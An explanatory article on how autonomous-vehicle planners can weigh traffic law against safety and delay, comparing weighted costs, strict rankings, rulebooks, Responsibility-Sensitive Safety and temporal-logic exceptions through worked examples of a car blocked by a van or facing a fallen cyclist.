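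The method fails when no path satisfies every limit. If the developer also ruled out any risk of a collision, the planner would find no permitted path around the cyclist and would need a fallback, such as braking hard. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, therefore treat no outcome as forbidden, so that a car can compare even catastrophic outcomes and choose the least bad.

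### A weighted sum of costs

A planner can instead give everything a price and choose the path with the lowest total:

cost = (w₁ × collision risk) + (w₂ × lines crossed) + (w₃ × seconds of delay)

Suppose the weights are 100,000 per collision, 50 per crossing and 1 per second. Waiting behind the van has a total penalty of 120. Passing it has a penalty of 100,000 × 0.0001 + 50 + 5 = 65, so the car passes. If the weight for a crossing is 150, the penalty for passing rises to 165 and the car waits. The decision changes at a crossing weight of 105, and the traffic code does not specify whether a developer should set the weight above or below that figure.

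In the cyclist case, braking in the lane has a penalty of 30,000, while crossing the line has a penalty of 150 or 250, depending on the weight given to a crossing. The car crosses the line with either set of weights.

The main objection is that the weights convert collision risk into seconds of delay. Here, one collision counts as much as 100,000 seconds of delay, or about 28 hours. If the fleet passed 10,000 vans like this one, it would save about 319 hours and cause one collision on average. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the collision scrapes a mirror or kills someone, but the same weight applies to every collision.

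The car would also accept more danger to avoid a longer delay. If the van were going to stay for 1,000 seconds, the car would pass it at any collision risk below (1,000 − 55) ÷ 100,000, which is almost 1 per cent. With the collision weight raised to 10 million, the car would accept the original risk of 0.0001 only to avoid a delay of more than about 18 minutes, but it would still be trading safety for time.

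Some trade-off between safety and travel time is unavoidable, because every car trip exposes people to a little risk to save the passengers time. Legislators make a similar trade-off when they set speed limits. The stronger objection is that a developer would make this trade-off privately, using numbers that outsiders rarely see.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose weights are meant to behave more like a ranking. The planner sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The penalty weights span a factor of 100 million from the top tier to the bottom. Ten times a second, the planner chooses a path for the next three seconds that minimises the total penalty for breaking rules, plus smaller penalties for things like abrupt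 steering.

Even such widely spaced weights don't guarantee the order of priority. Each penalty grows with the square of the violation, so reducing a safety violation to a thousandth of its size reduces its penalty to a millionth. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a small safety violation. They accepted this partly because solving the tiers one after another would take longer.

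They tested the planner in 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo's recorded traffic, and compared it with a replay of the recorded driver's actions. Across 16 safety and regulatory rules, average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points lower than in the replay. However, compliance fell by 2.3 points for the speed limit and by 2.1 and 2.9 points for two rules about staying on suitable road surfaces, mostly in the hardest scenarios. The planner had no specific term for stop signs, giving way at crosswalks or straying out of its lane, so the test provides little evidence of how it would treat a solid line.

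### A strict ranking

A strict ranking avoids putting a price on safety, because lower aims count only as tie-breakers:

path x is better than path y if x does better on the highest-ranked aim on which they differ

Suppose the system compares its options first by collision risk, then by lines crossed, then by delay. The car crosses the line to avoid the cyclist, because the collision risk is 0.001 if it crosses and 0.3 if it doesn't. It waits behind the van, because the risk is 0 if it waits and 0.0001 if it crosses. It would wait for as long as the van stayed, because delay counts only when options tie on both risk and lines crossed.

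A trivial difference in estimated risk can therefore decide what the car does. Suppose waiting carried a small risk that another driver would hit the car from behind. The car would wait if the software put that risk at 0.00009 but pass if it put it at 0.00011. No car can estimate risks that precisely, yet the line and the delay would play no part in the choice.

One remedy is to ignore tiny risks. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a threshold and counts only the excess:

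counted risk = max(estimated risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 0.001, waiting and passing tie on safety because both have a counted risk of 0. The planner then compares how many lines each option crosses, so the car still waits. The developer could rank avoiding delay above avoiding line crossings, but then the car would cross a solid line to save one second.

The threshold also ignores small risks that add up across a fleet. A collision risk of 0.0001 is negligible for one manoeuvre, but a fleet that takes it 10,000 times would still have one collision on average. Ignoring the risk gives it a weight of zero, which is lower than its weight in the weighted sum.

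Wongpiromsarn uses an example to show how much the threshold matters. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and a group of pedestrians is on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding a collision ranks above keeping to the lane, which ranks above comfort and traffic flow. The severity of a collision is the square of the car's speed on impact.

| Path | Chance that someone steps out | Severity if they do | Expected severity |
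|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the same speed but move 1 metre out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently has the highest expected severity, because some pedestrians take it to mean that the car is giving way. The best path depends on thresholds that someone must set first. If a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should carry on as before. If it isn't, the car should brake to a stop, or move over if the threshold for leaving the lane is at least a metre.

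Wongpiromsarn based the example on a crash in Romania, where a Tesla steered around someone who had fallen in its path and hit an oncoming car. The collision rule has to cover everyone the car might hit, not just the person directly ahead.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, found the blocked-lane problem in a simulation. Their software first looks for a path that satisfies all eight of its rules. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and tries again, working up the ranking. In one scenario, a parked vehicle blocked the way, a pedestrian was getting out of it and another vehicle was moving nearby. The software relaxed only the minimum-speed rule, which ranked lowest, so the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. Xiao and colleagues thought this might not be desirable, so they relaxed the lane rule themselves,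 and the car went round.

### Turning a ranking into one reward

Strict ranking can also be slow. With N rules, a planner may have to try up to 2ᴺ combinations of rules to satisfy, or more than 32,000 for 15 rules. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) express the whole ranking as one number.

They start from the rank of a path, where 1 is the best:

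rank = 2ᴺ − (2ᴺ⁻¹s₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²s₂ + … + s_N)

Rule 1 is the most important, and sᵢ is 1 if the path satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't. With three rules, a path that satisfies all of them has rank 8 − (4 + 2 + 1) = 1. A path that breaks only the least important rule has rank 2, and one that breaks all three has rank 8.

The planner then looks for the path with the highest reward:

reward = Σ (aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × sᵢ + ρᵢ / N)

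The sum covers all the rules. The number a is slightly more than 2 (Veer and colleagues use 2.01), and ρᵢ measures how comfortably the path satisfies rule i, or how badly it breaks it. With three rules, satisfying the first is worth about 8.12, the second 4.04 and the third 2.01. The first is worth more than the other two together, so no combination of lesser rules can outweigh it. The ρᵢ terms are too small to change this order and only separate paths of equal rank.

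In the van example, the rules could be to keep collision risk at or below 0.001, to cross no solid line, and to lose no more than 30 seconds. Without the small ρᵢ terms, waiting scores 8.12 + 4.04 = 12.16 and passing scores 8.12 + 2.01 = 10.13, so the car waits. In the cyclist example, crossing the line scores 10.13 and braking in the lane scores 6.05, so the car crosses the line.

Veer and colleagues simulated a planner that first picked the best of 7,776 rough paths and then adjusted it in small steps. For these adjustments, they replaced the abrupt change from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that the software could calculate which changes would help. Computing each plan took less than 0.14 seconds. When the car was going too fast to stop behind a stationary vehicle and the next lane was occupied, it crossed a solid line onto the hard shoulder. When it was going slowly enough to stop, it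 stopped and stayed there. The simulations gave the planner the other vehicles' future movements, which a real car has to predict.

The weakness of this reward is that it depends mostly on whether a path breaks a rule, not on how badly. Suppose crossing the line for the cyclist carried a risk of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Both paths would then break the collision rule. Braking in the lane would earn 6.05 and crossing 2.01, so the car would stay in its lane, where the risk is 30 times as high. A developer could fix this by adding more collision rules, with limits of 0.01 and 0.1, and ranking them above the rule about the line.

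### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues' rulebooks keep the size of each violation and don't require every rule to have a place in a single order. They developed the method at nuTonomy, a maker of self-driving software. A rulebook has two parts:

- Each rule r gives every possible outcome x a violation score, r(x) ≥ 0, where 0 means full compliance.
- A pre-order says which rules take priority. Of any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave them unranked.

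Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

The scores are meant to guide the car when it has to break a rule. If every speeding violation scored 1, a car already over the limit would have no reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone hits them as slowly as possible.

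Suppose a rulebook puts collision risk first, with the threshold of 0.001, and ranks line crossing and delay below it but not against each other. The car crosses the line for the cyclist. With the van, waiting avoids crossing the line and passing avoids the delay. No higher-ranked rule favours one over the other, so the rulebook allows either. This isn't necessarily a defect, since a national regulator could settle the priority of safety and leave the rest to local authorities or manufacturers.

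If a developer ranks crossing the line and delay equally, the method can also add their scores using weights. With weights of 50 per crossing and 1 per second of delay, waiting scores 120 and passing scores 55, so the car passes. Collision risk still ranks above both, so a long delay can't justify a risk above the threshold. This seems better than adding all the scores together, because an error in the weights would mostly cause a delay or a minor violation.

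Weighted sums and strict rankings are both special cases of rulebooks, as *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out. In a weighted sum all the rules have equal rank, and in a strict ranking they form a single order.

In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 (including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals), divided into about a dozen priority groups. They thought that informed public discussion and regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the priorities for safety and liability.

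Priorities can also depend on who is driving and why. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put making progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. It also includes a method that reorders groups of rules until the rulebook agrees as closely as possible with people's judgements of sample drives. This method could help with matters of taste, such as how much room to leave a parked car, but majority preferences are a weaker guide to whom the car should protect.

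### Following distance and fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of rules about distances and responses, fits into this scheme as a precise definition of one important rule. Its minimum distance behind another vehicle is:

distance = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

The car behind travels at speed v and the vehicle ahead at speed u. The formula assumes that the car behind takes time t to respond and might accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

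Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres an hour), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum safe distance is 7 + 0.25 + 28.125 − 12.25, or about 23 metres. If the gap becomes shorter than this, the car has to brake until the gap is safe again.

The formula doesn't include road markings, so it can't determine whether the car should pass the van. It should make emergencies like the fallen cyclist rarer but won't prevent them all, because a falling cyclist may stop more abruptly than B allows. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another, which favours crossing into an empty lane.

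Censi and colleagues say that a rulebook can capture the same idea of responsibility with two collision rules. One scores collisions that would be the car's fault, and a lower-ranked one scores collisions that others cause. They tried this in a research car's planning software by giving it false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop.

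With a single collision rule, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit a vehicle there, because swerving gave the car slightly more distance to slow down before impact. With two rules, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. D'Amato and colleagues' legal ranking would also keep the car in its lane, since swerving would breach its duty to the driver in the opposite lane.

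The two approaches could treat pedestrians differently, because a rule about the car's fault may depend on whether other people are obeying the law. Suppose the brakes fail, one person is crossing ahead on green, and another is crossing on red in a neighbouring lane that the car may lawfully enter. If the developer counts only the collision with the person on green as the car's fault, the car will steer into the person on red. D'Amato and colleagues' duty of care protects both people, so it wouldn't allow the swerve. A regulator reviewing a rulebook would need to check how it defines fault as well as where fault ranks.

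### Exceptions written into the rules

All the methods so far keep the rule about the solid line as it is and decide how much it matters. A developer can instead use temporal logic to change what counts as breaking it. In this notation, a total ban on crossing is:

G ¬cross

G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". A version with two exceptions is:

G (cross → (clear ∧ (H₃₀ blocked ∨ emergency)))

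In words, the car may start to cross the line only when the opposite lane is clear and one of two other conditions holds: something has blocked the car's own lane throughout the last 30 seconds (H₃₀), or a collision is imminent and the car has no lawful way to avoid it.

These exceptions can be added to an absolute limit, which would then let the car cross the line for the cyclist. Under a strict ranking, they also let the car pass the van if the planner ignores risks up to 0.001. Suppose the car has already waited 30 seconds and the estimates in the table apply from then on. Waiting and passing tie on safety, and neither violates the line rule because the exception now permits crossing. The planner then compares the delays, and the car passes. Without the risk threshold, the collision risk of 0.0001 would still make the car wait.

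Morignot and Nashashibi wrote an exception like this in 2012, using a rule language simpler than temporal logic. Their car may cross the line if it has stopped behind another vehicle, the opposite lane is clear and its "driver emotion" has changed from relaxed to nervous. The emotion stands in for a timer. They don't say how long the car should wait, which they regard as a question for psychologists.

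Their work also shows how easily an exception can omit a necessary condition. A companion rule lets the car drive onto the pavement to get past an obstacle but, unlike the rule about the opposite lane, doesn't require the pavement to be clear. This is harmless in a demonstration, but a car that followed the rule literally could hit a pedestrian.

No list of exceptions is complete. The formula above doesn't cover a police officer who waves the car across the line, or an ambulance that needs the car to move over. It also leaves the car stuck if the van has stopped just before a bend, because the opposite lane will never be visibly clear. Each new exception needs conditions that the car can detect. Manas and colleagues describe a system with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle "with caution", and somebody has to specify which speeds and distances count as cautious.

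The table shows what a car would do under each of these methods.

| Method | Blocked lane | Fallen cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Law as an absolute limit | Waits | Brakes in its lane |
| Weighted sum, 50 per crossing | Passes | Crosses |
| Weighted sum, 150 per crossing | Waits | Crosses |
| Strict ranking | Waits | Crosses |
| Strict ranking, ignoring risks up to 0.001 | Waits | Crosses |
| Rulebook with the line and the delay unranked, ignoring risks up to 0.001 | May do either | Crosses |
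| Strict ranking with both exceptions, ignoring risks up to 0.001 | Passes after 30 seconds | Crosses |

Apart from the absolute limit, the methods give different results only in the van case. They agree in the cyclist case because staying in the lane is 300 times as dangerous as crossing. The choice of method would matter more in an emergency where the options were closer in risk, or where the car had to choose between people.

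### Recording why the car broke a rule

A car that is allowed to break rules needs to leave evidence that it had a good reason. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner records how far it relaxes each rule, ten times a second. Over the 150 scenarios, it relaxed its required distance from other road users in 2.5 per cent of steps and the speed limit in 1.6 per cent, although relaxing the distance carried a much larger penalty. This doesn't prove that the planner got its priorities wrong, since a car often can't restore a gap by speeding. But an engineer could use the log to find and check the steps where the planner relaxed the distance.

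Manas and colleagues describe logs that include the legal reason for a car's action. If a car crosses a line to avoid an accident, the system with layered exceptions records both the violation and the exception that permitted it. Another system they review might record that a car went 0.2 metres over the lane boundary to avoid an obstacle, and that this was acceptable in an emergency.

Sartor and colleagues add an explanation that people can read. The vehicles in their simulation use rules written in a restricted form of English, and the software can save each step of the reasoning and turn it back into sentences. An investigator could then see what a car did at a junction and which rule it applied when it entered.

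Such a log can still be wrong. If the car misclassifies a queue of traffic as a parked van, it will record a blocked lane and a valid exception. The log should therefore include the sensor data, so that someone else can check the facts. Jian and colleagues used a more independent check in their driving competition, where a separate monitor in the boot of each car received data on the movements of all the vehicles and identified violations.

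A log should also include the paths that the planner rejected. The necessity defence fails if the driver had a reasonable lawful alternative, and a record of the chosen path alone can't show whether there was one. Xiao and colleagues' software could help because it can also evaluate a drive afterwards. It searches for a path that would have broken the rules less, and fails the drive if it finds one.

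This would be too strict as a legal test, because a court would ask whether the alternative was reasonable, not whether it was marginally better. In one scenario, the software failed a drive that broke only the minimum speed limit, with a violation score of 0.682, because it had found a path with a score of 0.539. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that even a slightly better alternative is enough to fail a drive, and suggest adding a "provisional pass" that would lead to further investigation.

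### Letting a language model propose options

Manas and colleagues warn that language models can invent rules, misinterpret exceptions and reach inconsistent conclusions, which they consider unacceptable in a safety-critical system. A developer can still use a model's knowledge without letting it set the priorities. For example, a rulebook could replace the absolute limits that SANDRA uses to check a model's proposals. Wongpiromsarn designed the threshold version of the rulebook to compare paths from any source, including machine-learned ones.

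Such a system might work as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and proposes a few manoeuvres, such as waiting, passing the van or turning into a side street.
2. The planner turns them into paths, and adds a standard set that always includes braking in the lane and swerving to either side.
3. Separate software estimates the collision risk, violations and delay for each path from the sensor data.
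4. The rulebook ranks the paths. The car follows the best one and records the scores of the others.

The standard set of paths matters because the rulebook can only rank the paths it is given. If the model proposed only ways of braking for the fallen cyclist, crossing the line would not be an option. The model may also be too slow to propose anything in an emergency, so the planner must be able to work without it.

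The scores have to come from the sensors for a similar reason. If the model could mark the lane as blocked, it could trigger the exception by mistake, or because an impatient passenger had told it that the van had been there for a long time.

With these precautions, a model's preference for lawful pedestrians or larger groups wouldn't determine whom the car protects, because the rulebook would rank every path. The model could still help choose when the rulebook allows more than one option. If a regulator allowed cars either to wait behind a van or to pass it, the model could consider whether a passenger was late or nervous about overtaking.

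Before the car is on the road, a language model could also suggest situations that the written exceptions don't cover. Manas and colleagues describe a method where legal experts write rules in restricted English and conventional software translates them into temporal logic, always in the same way. A model could propose an exception for the van parked before a bend, and a lawyer could decide whether to adopt it and how to word it.
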